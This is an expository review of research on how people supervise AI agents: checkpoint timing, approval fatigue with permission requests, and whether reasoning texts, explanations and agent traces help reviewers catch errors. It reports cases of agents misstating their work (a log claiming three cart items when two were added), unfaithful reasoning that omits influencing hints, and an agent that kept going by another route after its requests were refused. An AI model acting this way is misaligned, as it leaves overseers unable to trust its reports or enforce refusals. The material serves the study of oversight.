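An approved plan doesn't determine everything an agent does, so many agents also ask for permission as they work. These stops can save time when an agent often makes mistakes. They are a weaker safeguard than they appear, because people approve many of the bad actions an agent proposes and seem to catch fewer as the number of requests grows.

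### Four places to stop

An agent that books a trip may take dozens of small actions, such as opening pages, entering dates and paying. It can ask for approval before each one. It can complete several steps, then stop at a checkpoint for the user to judge the work so far. It can act freely until it is about to do something risky, such as paying or deleting a file. Or it can finish the job and show the result.

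A request before an action can prevent harm, while a checkpoint or a final review can only discover it.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou and colleagues tried nine agents and found that most ran from start to finish without stopping. Some paused, but only when they could not continue, for instance because they lacked login details. Seven of the eight people in a preliminary study disliked checking only at the end. Participants did not want to check everything either, and one said "I'd rather do it myself" if that were required.

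### How a checkpoint saves time

The eight people used existing agents for tasks such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. When something went wrong, they usually followed the same cycle. They checked whether the final screen matched what they expected, and if it didn't, they diagnosed the problem by reviewing the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one. They corrected it by telling the agent what to do instead, and the agent redid the work from that step onwards.

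A late check means fewer interruptions but leaves more steps to search and repeat. Zhou and colleagues express this trade-off as an expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i, and the agent will next stop at step j. The expected time to finish the task is:

T[i, j] = confirm + P(all right) × best[j] + the sum, for each step m from i + 1 to j, of P(first error at m) × (diagnose + correct + redo + best[m − 1])

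- **confirm** = the time the user takes to judge the work at step j
- **P(all right)** = the chance that every step from i + 1 to j succeeded, which is the product of their success rates
- **best[j]** = the expected time from step j to the end, with later stops placed to make it as short as possible
- **P(first error at m)** = the chance that the steps between i and m succeeded and step m failed
- **diagnose** = the time to inspect the steps one by one, from i + 1 to m
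- **correct** = the time to tell the agent how to fix step m
- **redo** = the time the agent takes to repeat steps m to j
- **best[m − 1]** = the expected time from the last right step to the end, which counts because the repeated steps can fail again

The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time on any schedule. Correction time doesn't affect the choice of schedule either, because someone has to fix every error eventually. A program can therefore find the quickest set of stops by working backwards from the last step.

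A task with two steps shows how this works. Let each confirmation, inspection and repeated step cost one unit of time, ignore correction, and suppose that each step succeeds half the time. Start with the situation in which the user has verified step one and only step two remains. The user confirms step two, at a cost of 1. Half the time it is wrong, which costs one inspection and one repeat and puts the user back in the same situation. If L is the expected time:

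L = 1 + 0.5 × (2 + L), so L = 4

Now suppose the agent stops after step one as well as at the end. The user confirms step one. Half the time it is right, and the remaining work costs 4. Otherwise the user inspects one step, the agent repeats it, and they start again:

C = 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (2 + C), so C = 8

If the agent stops only at the end, both steps are right a quarter of the time and the task is finished. Half the time step one is wrong, which costs one inspection and two repeats before they start again. In the remaining quarter only step two is wrong, which costs two inspections, one repeat and then L:

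E = 1 + 0.5 × (3 + E) + 0.25 × (3 + 4), so E = 8.5

The early check is slightly quicker. With a more reliable agent, the order reverses:

| Success rate of each step | Check after step one and at the end | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 80% | 3.50 | 2.95 |

The two schedules take equally long when each step succeeds about 62% of the time. These figures apply when the schedule stays the same after an error. The published formula allows a switch to the quicker schedule after an error, which slightly reduces the slower one's time (to 8.25 in the first row and 3.39 in the second) but does not change which is better.

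Longer tasks follow the same pattern. For a 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues calculated that the agent should stop after nearly every step if each succeeds 70% of the time or less. Above 80%, the number of stops falls quickly, and at 99% a single check at the end is quickest, even though about 15% of runs would still contain an error. When some steps are less reliable than others, the agent should stop more often around those steps. Checkpoints meant only to save time are therefore much less useful with more reliable agents.

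### The experiment with checkpoints

Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game Overcooked. They did each task once with the calculated checkpoints and once with a check only at the end, and the agent went wrong at the same point both times.

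| | Change in total time with checkpoints |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 13.5% shorter (229 seconds instead of 265) |
| Shopping | 17.4% shorter |
| Image editing | 7.5% shorter |
| Overcooked | 15.6% shorter |
| Error early in the task | about 29% shorter |
| Error in the middle | about 2% shorter |
| Error late in the task | 4.5% longer |

Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the checkpoints and seven preferred a single check at the end. Each confirmation took 38% less time with checkpoints, because people had only the latest steps to consider.

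The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because every run in the comparison contained an error. At the success rates the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and a checkpoint in those runs only adds time. The experiment supports stopping partway, but it had no condition with evenly spaced stops, so it cannot show that the formula chooses better places to stop than a simple rule would.

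People spent about 78% of the time waiting for the agent, and much of the benefit came from the agent having less work to repeat. Someone who answers emails while the agent runs would gain less from this and would have to interrupt that work at every checkpoint. The formula includes the seconds spent confirming but not the effort of returning to other work.

### Whether people notice an error when asked

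The calculation applies to tasks where right and wrong are clearly different, an early error spoils later steps, and the agent does not recover by itself. It also assumes that users always recognise a mistake at a checkpoint, but in the preliminary study, people failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 runs. In two of these, the agent had chosen a debatable hotel. In the other three, people saw that something was wrong but could not find where it had started.

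Missed errors can cancel the benefit of a checkpoint. In the earlier two-step task with a 50% success rate, if the user catches only a share q of the errors at the first check but always notices the rest at the end, the expected time is 10 − 2q. A user who catches every error at the first check needs 8 units, as before. One who catches 75% needs 8.5, the same as with no early check, and one who catches 60% needs 8.8.

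People are likely to miss errors when they review an agent's actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. It is a position paper, but two experiments have measured how often people let a bad action through.

In Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user wanted. Participants who had to approve each action allowed 40% of the overreaching actions they saw (96 of 238).

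Another group in Yan's experiment set four rules in advance. Among the first 94 participants, these rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95% confidence interval 10 to 40). People had told the agent to ask them in most cases, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions it asked about.

People did much worse in the second experiment, which was larger. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who worked on code with an agent. Partway through the session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People who edited an AI's plans also checked less as a session went on.

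The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result in support of its decision to replace most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. They may have done worse than Yan's participants because bad requests were much rarer, and a person who has approved 50 harmless commands has little reason to expect the next one to be harmful.

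Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of requests were harmless, so this figure alone does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic contrasts it with the 39% of plans that users reject. People may read plans more carefully, but rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

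### How developers oversee agents in practice

Developers say they read permission requests selectively. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said close reading defeats the purpose of a fast agent, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something."

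Users pay most attention to requests that could do damage. About 77% said they look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% when a request is unexpected. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to allow read-only access. So even when an agent asks about everything, many users review only the risky actions, which they have to pick out from many harmless ones.

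These are self-reports, and they probably make people look more careful than they are. In the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions. That is hard to reconcile with the 13.6% of testers who refused a dangerous command, although the two groups were different people.

Usage records show that many developers eventually stop approving individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions in Claude Code let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

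Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an agent that runs without asking also gives users more chances to interrupt, and people who continue for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much, so not every interruption caught a mistake.

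Claude Code also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops and asked for approval or confirmation in only 11%. Users can choose between approaches based on their own preferences, which the agent doesn't know, but to answer a permission request they often have to judge a technical command that the agent may understand better.

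Approval is only one part of supervision. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing what it produced. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, half of the respondents said they set limits beforehand, 69% said they interrupted or redirected the agent as it worked, and 52% said they checked the result. But 40% also said they let it run with little monitoring.

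The developers in the interviews aimed for oversight that was efficient rather than perfect. Some took passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. Mitchell and colleagues report from the same interviews that developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Both shortcuts save time, but tests cover only what someone thought to test, and agents depart from their plans. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at one large technology company, and the researchers deliberately chose heavy users, so less experienced people may have more trouble.

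Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 developers supervise coding agents on their own projects and then looked at discussions on Reddit. Developers on Reddit reduced the burden of supervision by putting more effort into planning, having other agents do some of the supervising, and turning repeated corrections into reusable instructions. All three methods move work away from the moment of approval. The study describes how people organise supervision but did not measure whether fewer errors got through.

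Permissions also control less than users may think. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change one project, and it changed others too. Another refused several requests. The agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach, and the user could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. From the refusal of one command, an agent cannot tell whether the user objects to that command or to the whole approach.

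### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

A supervisor who is watching for an agent's errors may still overlook a manipulative design on the page. Many websites use such designs, often called dark patterns, which include boxes ticked in advance and extra items added to a shopping cart. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Twenty-two people did the tasks on eight of the sites themselves and supervised OpenAI's web agent Operator on the other eight. They watched recordings of the agent and could let it continue, pause it or skip the task.

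Tang and colleagues report that supervision reduced susceptibility in 14 of the 16 tasks, but in their figures the avoidance rate was higher in ten, tied at 100% in four and lower in two. Some gains were large, such as the rise in avoidance from 33% to 80% for pre-ticked boxes and from 46% to 82% for deliberately confusing questions. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the individual percentages are rough.

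The study compared people working alone with people supervising an agent, so the improvement may have come from the agent. When the researchers tested Operator without a supervisor, it avoided the trick in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Supervised runs avoided the trick at least 91% of the time in those 11 tasks, but only 54% of the time on average in the other five. Even when the agent stopped at the right moment, people often agreed to what the website wanted.

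Supervision also had drawbacks. People looked mainly at whatever the agent had selected and missed the rest of the page. They reported noticing nothing manipulative 66% of the time, compared with 59% when they worked alone. One person said of the other products on a page, "I did not even see other ones." Following the agent's written plan alongside its actions added to their workload, and they felt less in control. The recordings may have contributed to that feeling, since nobody could take over and do a step by hand.

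Some of the protection came from participants abandoning the task. If the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, participants often ended the task, which counted as avoiding the trick even if they had not noticed it. Ending the task is a reasonable response to a suspicious website, but it leaves the shopping unfinished.

### When a stop is worth making

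The rule for clarifying questions weighed the cost of a wrong guess against the cost of asking. A request for approval needs one more term, because the person may not notice the mistake. A stop is worthwhile when:

chance of a wrong action × chance that the person catches it × harm prevented > cost of the interruption

Suppose an agent writes emails to clients, 1% of them contain a serious mistake, and each mistake takes two hours to repair. Reading an email before approving it takes 15 seconds. Checking is worthwhile if the reader catches 60% of mistakes, because it saves an average of 43 seconds of repair time per email, but at 14% it saves only 10 seconds, and letting the agent send everything would be quicker. Both catch rates are close to those in the two experiments on permission requests.

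The harm from a mistaken action depends largely on whether the user can undo it. If a user can restore a deleted file with one click, the agent can delete it and list the deletion in a report. If no backup exists, it makes sense for the agent to stop for approval, even if the agent is very reliable and the user is inattentive. But an inattentive user would still approve most bad deletions, so it is safer to make a backup first or to prevent the agent from deleting files. Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission requests should state whether the user can undo the action and how.

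Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface. Claude classified the actions, and half of them came from software engineering, where undoing a change is often easy. An agent that stopped only for irreversible actions would interrupt people far less often. None of these studies varied the number of requests, so it is uncertain whether people would read each one properly if there were fewer.

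For work that people can undo, the error rate matters more. Checkpoints suit long tasks in which the agent often fails and early mistakes spoil later steps. As the agent improves, a check at the end becomes quicker. That check works only if people can find mistakes in finished work, and reviewers of AI-written code miss many defects. Designers should measure the error rate because impressions can mislead. Participants in the checkpoint experiment, for example, considered shopping trivial and wanted few stops, although the agent often failed at it.

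How much an approval request delays the work depends on what the user is doing. If they are already watching the screen, it takes a few seconds, but an agent that needs approval at midnight may wait until morning. For long unattended jobs, it makes sense to settle preferences at the start, confine the agent to a copy of the files and collect any irreversible actions for one review. Each unnecessary request may also make the user less attentive to the next one.

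Zhou and colleagues suggest that a system could begin with frequent stops and space them out as it records successes. Those records should come from tests or from errors that surface later, not from the user's approvals. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system that counted every approval as a success would ask less often as its user stopped reading the requests.

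## Showing people how the AI reached its result

When an agent finishes a job without stopping, its user has to judge the work afterwards. Many interfaces try to help by showing how the AI reached its result. In experiments, this often makes people more willing to accept the AI's answers, or more confident in their own judgement, without making them clearly better at catching its mistakes. Some layouts seem to help people find errors in short maths solutions, but a redesigned display of an agent's work did not help people catch more wrong answers.

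### Explanations, reasoning texts and traces

Suppose an agent works out whether a family should buy annual passes to an aquarium. An *explanation* is an argument for the answer, for example that passes are cheaper if the family visits four times a year. The AI usually writes it after reaching the answer. A *reasoning text*, or chain of thought, is what the model writes before it answers, including false starts and second thoughts. A *trace* is a record of the pages the agent opened and the actions it took, with screenshots of what it found.

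An explanation can contain a sound argument and still give the wrong price. A screenshot of the aquarium's price list lets the user check the price without relying on the AI's account. But most traces mix such evidence with the agent's descriptions of what it did, and those descriptions can be wrong.

The categories are even harder to separate in commercial products. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the reasoning text instead of the original.

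### Why a reasoning text may not show what produced the answer

A model's reasoning text may not show how it reached its answer, even though it reads like a person thinking aloud. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), for the text to be faithful, the information that decides the answer has to pass from the question through the text to the answer. An unfaithful text is plausible, but the model gets from the question to the answer without using it. One test is to alter the text and see whether the answer changes.

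In another test, researchers plant a hint in the question, such as a remark that an expert thinks the answer is B. If the model then chooses B without mentioning the hint, its text omits something that influenced the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a study by Anthropic in which models acknowledged some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. The paper also reports a keyword search across 12 models with downloadable weights, which found words acknowledging the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers that followed. A user who reads only the answer and its explanation may therefore miss an acknowledgment that appears in the reasoning text.

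The measured rate of faithfulness depends heavily on the scoring method. *Lie to Me* (2026) scored the same reasoning texts in two ways and found 69.7% of them faithful by one method and 82.6% by the other.

Even when the text does affect the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which parts mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by how much it changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer:

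importance of a step = chance of that answer with the step − chance of that answer without it

To estimate these chances, they had small Qwen3 models finish the same solution 50 times from each point in it. In one geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made a mistake. The first time, it was checking the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its eventual answer did not change. The second time, it was checking the coordinates of one point and found a sign error, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. The two sentences look equally important on the page. Language models used to pick out the important steps did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score.

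Du and colleagues tested AI judges, not people. Their measure also gives a low score to any step that the model would have reached anyway by another route, even if the solution depends on it, so a low score does not mean that the solution did not need the step.

An explanation that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer can still be useful. A user who follows a valid proof has checked the answer, regardless of how the model found it. The danger is greater for users who cannot follow the argument and accept the answer because the model appears to have thought hard.

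### Earlier experiments with explanations

Before chatbots wrote out their reasoning, researchers tested simpler explanations, such as highlighting the words that most influenced a classifier. Many found that explanations made people more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in the studies they reviewed, the AI alone would have been more accurate still. In an experiment on house prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, for example, people working alone were wrong by an average of $331,000, people with a model by $232,000, and the model alone by $200,000. When the AI is that much better, people can improve just by agreeing with it more often, without learning to recognise its errors.

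Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In their studies, 1,626 people either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. People using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, which is synergy, but explanations added no significant benefit over showing how confident the AI was. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. *AutoAnalysis* found larger gains over unaided people in experiments with explanations, but that comparison was between different experiments.

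In a pilot study with beer reviews, the interface highlighted evidence for either the AI's answer alone or both possible answers. Showing both sides made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but it did not raise overall accuracy. Researchers have since tested the same idea with language models.

### What reasoning texts do to people's judgement

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether reading an AI's reasoning distracts people from what only they know. In the experiment, 752 people acted as hiring managers with advice from Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 candidates, both the person and the AI saw ratings of education and experience. For the next 20, the person also saw a rating of personality fit, which mattered more than either education or experience, and knew that the AI did not have it. Everyone made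 a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. One group saw no reasoning, one saw a single line of reasoning, and one saw three lines of reasoning that reached the same conclusion.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, person knew more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
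| Accuracy gained from the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Seeing the reasoning made people more likely to follow an AI they knew was missing the most important fact. Shortening the reasoning did not help. The loss in accuracy was modest, and the last row probably exaggerates it. Reasoning had slightly improved decisions about the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was usually wise, so people who saw it had less room to improve.

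The effect may differ when people can partly follow the working in the text. Palod and colleagues gave 125 high school graduates difficult science and maths problems with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong, and each participant saw the answers in one of five forms. The last column of the table gives d′, which is higher when people are better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

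| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right, but their figures do not support this for the full reasoning text. It raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. By d′, it did about as well as the two-sided argument, which the researchers recommend. But each percentage reflects only about 100 judgements by 25 people, so a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance, and most of the table cannot support firm conclusions. In every group,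 people accepted around half of the wrong answers.

People's ratings again favored the less helpful explanation. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the actual reasoning text. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the argument after the AI had answered, and people who saw it accepted more wrong answers than any other group.

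People miss some flaws in an AI's reasoning much more often than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one moral judgement about a picture and a short story, along with an AI's reasoning, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. When the reasoning contradicted itself, 69% of people reported an error, and when it included an invented detail, 66% did. When it skipped an important step, only 39% did. When it had no error, 15.5% still reported one. Compared with neutral wording, confident phrases such as "without doubt" reduced the odds that people reported an error by about 39% but did not change their trust ratings.

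Everyone in that experiment saw a reasoning text, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have judged better without one. It does suggest that careful reading is a poor way to catch omissions. Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but to notice a missing step they have to work out what should have been there.

### Whether a different layout helps

How an AI's reasoning is presented affects how easily people find mistakes in it, but more structure does not always help. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people looked for planted errors in reasoning that GPT-5 wrote in six formats. With plain step-by-step text, people located the error 95.5% of the time and reported an error in sound reasoning 7.7% of the time. When the model wrote a plan first and then carried it out,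 the figures were 57.1% and 19.2%.

The plan-first format was also the overall favourite, but only narrowly, with 13 votes to 11 for plain steps. The difference in false alarms is similarly small, as rates of 7.7% and 19.2% would correspond to two and five mistakes in 26 judgements. The gap in locating errors is more convincing, but some of it may be due to differences in wording, because the model wrote a new text for each format.

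*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) avoided that problem by laying out the same steps in different ways. The study gave 125 students worked solutions to school maths problems. Some students saw ordinary text, and the others saw coloured text they could step through, a program with its variables displayed, or a diagram linking each quantity to the next. Students identified the exact faulty step 66.1% of the time with ordinary text and 85.2% with the diagram, and the other two layouts came close to the diagram.

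Students also judged more accurately whether solutions were right, scoring 85.6% with the diagram and 73.5% with ordinary text. But nine of every ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90%, higher than every group. The result for locating errors is more informative, because rejecting everything would not have produced a good score. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, error location and time, which is almost certainly a mistake, so the strength of the statistical evidence is uncertain.

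The findings of these two studies are compatible. A plan written above the solution gives people more to read and may draw their attention away from the calculation, while a diagram that shows where each number came from makes the calculation easier to check. Both studies used short solutions with one planted error, and everything the reader needed to find it was on the screen. But an agent's work may run to dozens of pages, and its mistake may be that it never opened a relevant page.

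### Working through the AI's steps

An interface can also make people do the steps themselves rather than only showing them. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people who checked facts with an AI built on GPT-3.5 and a smaller model. The AI broke each claim into three questions. For a claim about a trade agreement, the questions were whether the agreement was a treaty, whether it covered services and whether every member of the World Trade Organization had joined. Everyone answered first, then saw the AI's advice and answered again.

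One group saw only the AI's final verdict on each claim. A second group also saw the AI's steps and its answer at each one. A third had to judge each step from supporting documents before seeing the AI's answers. A fourth did the same and also had to rate how useful each document was. The AI was right about seven of the ten claims.

| Group | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
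|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the verdict | 86% | 34% | 71% |
| Also saw the AI's steps | 86% | 24% | 67% |
| Judged each step first | 80% | 34% | 66% |
| Also rated the documents | 74% | 32% | 62% |

The group with the least information was the most accurate. When people started out right and the AI was wrong, those who saw the AI's steps without working through them kept their answer 47% of the time, compared with 73% for those who saw only the verdict.

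He et al. argue that working through the AI's steps helps people when its advice is misleading. On the three claims the AI got wrong, people who worked through the steps were right 34% of the time on average, the same as people who saw only the verdict. People who saw the steps without working through them did worse. Compared with seeing only the verdict, working through the steps helped people with a claim about a species of moth (26% right instead of 9%) and hurt them with one about a hotel company (15% instead of 33%). It also made people reject more good advice.

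People who judged the individual steps more accurately also did better on the final question (70% against 58%). That could mean the method works for people who take the steps seriously, or just that good fact-checkers are good at both. Asking people to rate the documents increased mental demand and produced the worst results, although the researchers had hoped it would make people more careful.

### Three studies of an agent's trace

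Agents produce the longest records. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use these records, all with the web agent Magentic-UI. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology firm who had experience with agents.

In the first study, people ran three tasks at once using the normal interface, which lists the plan, every action, summaries and screenshots. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 produced a wrong result. One participant asked the agent to order a pizza and two side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items as added to the cart, but the cart contained only two.

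The aquarium task went worst, with 10 of 12 attempts wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people learned that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington state, one because the agent mentioned it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and some had doubts they did not pursue. One saw that the agent was not using the official website, which they said "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway.

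The second study tested three shorter displays with 12 participants, eight of whom had also taken part in the first study. The participants looked at tasks the agent had finished using GPT-4o and judged whether its answers were right. The full trace stayed available beside each display.

- **Flowchart:** the agent's main actions in order, as linked boxes.
- **Citation:** a short written account of the answer, with links to screenshots.
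- **Specification:** a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification looks best, but each display had its own three tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. People also took the longest with the specification and consulted the full trace more often. The results are more useful as a reason to run a better test than as a way to rank the displays.

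People's comments help explain the flowchart's low score. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one thought they "could follow a similar process". A flowchart can show that the agent sensibly visited the right website and opened the staff directory, without showing that it misread the page. Judging the process is a reasonable way to find a bad strategy, but it can miss careless mistakes in carrying out a good one.

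For the third study, the researchers built the checklist and assumptions into the full trace. Selecting an item took the user to the matching text and to a highlighted part of a screenshot. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the evidence was missing, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong. This time the agent used GPT-5.

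| | Original trace | Redesigned display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 73% (35 of 48) | 77% (37 of 48) |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence in right answers accepted (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence in wrong answers accepted (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

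Accuracy differed by two judgements between the displays, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a moderate harm or a large benefit (g = 0.18, interval −0.52 to 0.94). The published averages imply that people caught the same number of errors with both displays, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. They caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, though that difference could also be due to chance (g = −0.65, interval −1.54 to 0.12).

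The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original trace, people were much less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so a doubtful user had some reason to look again. With the new display, that difference disappeared, and confidence in wrongly accepted answers rose by more than a point (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). The estimate comes from 11 judgements with each display, and the interval barely excludes zero, but it illustrates how a tool could produce false confidence.

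The green check marks may be part of the reason. The researchers made the checklists and highlights by hand, but based them on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly listed a requirement as met, that requirement got a green check mark. People could easily take the mark for an independent check, though it only repeated the agent's mistake. One participant said the mark made the system seem "100% confident". The study did not include a version without the marks, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

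People prepared the annotations, so the study also does not show how well an automatic version would work. Software might highlight the wrong screenshot or miss an assumption, but it could do better than the hand-made version if it checked the agent's claims instead of copying them. Participants could also use a web browser, and many redid parts of the task themselves, which may have made the difference between the two displays smaller than it would be in everyday use.

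### What a trace should show

The errors people missed suggest that a trace should list the agent's assumptions. An agent makes many small choices, such as whether to assume the family lives in the state or which day's ticket price to use. These choices can change the answer but do not justify interrupting the user. Listing them lets the user correct them without reconstructing the whole job. Participants in both later studies praised the lists, and some used them to find errors. However, an incomplete list can mislead, and two participants became suspicious when they saw few or no assumptions.

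A trace should also show what the agent looked for and did not find. In the aquarium task, "child price not found, estimated from the adult price" would have been more informative than a page of successful clicks. The experiment by Park and colleagues also suggests that traces should show these gaps, since people noticed omissions less than any other flaw. Participants in the studies of Magentic-UI also wanted to know which other sources the agent could have used. One said they could check individual facts but not whether the search had been complete.

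Summaries need links to the evidence behind them. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning texts repetitive and asked for shorter versions that highlighted assumptions and turning points. A summary alone would hide small mistakes. If "adult ticket price" in the summary links to the highlighted price on an aquarium's page, the user can check it without searching through every action the agent took. The link has to lead to the page itself, because the agent's description of the page is still the agent's own account.

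Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested these features only together. Their final display combined assumptions, missing evidence, links, highlights and check marks, so it is impossible to tell which features saved time and which raised confidence. The data-analysis tools by Kazemitabaar and colleagues have the same problem, because they displayed assumptions along with other features. None of these studies tested a list of missing information on its own, or a list of sources the agent had not consulted.

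A simple first step would be to remove the check marks. An experiment could give everyone the same assumptions and links, but show some people a green mark, others the words "the agent reports that it did this", and others no status at all. If the marks cause the false confidence, people who don't see them should be less sure of the wrong answers they accept. If those people are just as confident, the cause is more likely to be seeing so much tidy evidence, and rewording the labels will not fix the problem.

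## Helping people check the result itself

Users can also ignore the AI's account of its work and check the answer directly, by opening a source, redoing a sum or running a program. In experiments, links to sources and marks on uncertain figures helped people reject some wrong answers. But most people never opened the links, and programmers who could run the AI's code still missed most of its hidden defects.

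### What a check costs and what it can find

Checking a result has to take less effort than doing the task again. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), 90 people chose between pairs of SUVs for a delivery business. The better SUV had more cargo space for its length. People who used an ordinary search engine took about 3.4 minutes per choice. Others used an AI search tool that was built on GPT-3.5 and gave no sources, and they took about 1.6 minutes.

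The AI therefore saved 1.8 minutes, so a user who spends longer than that on checking would have been quicker with the search engine. Each choice depends on the cargo space and length of two vehicles, which makes four figures to check. If verifying a figure takes 30 seconds, verifying all four takes 2 minutes, which is more than the AI saved, while verifying only the most doubtful one still leaves the user 1.3 minutes ahead.

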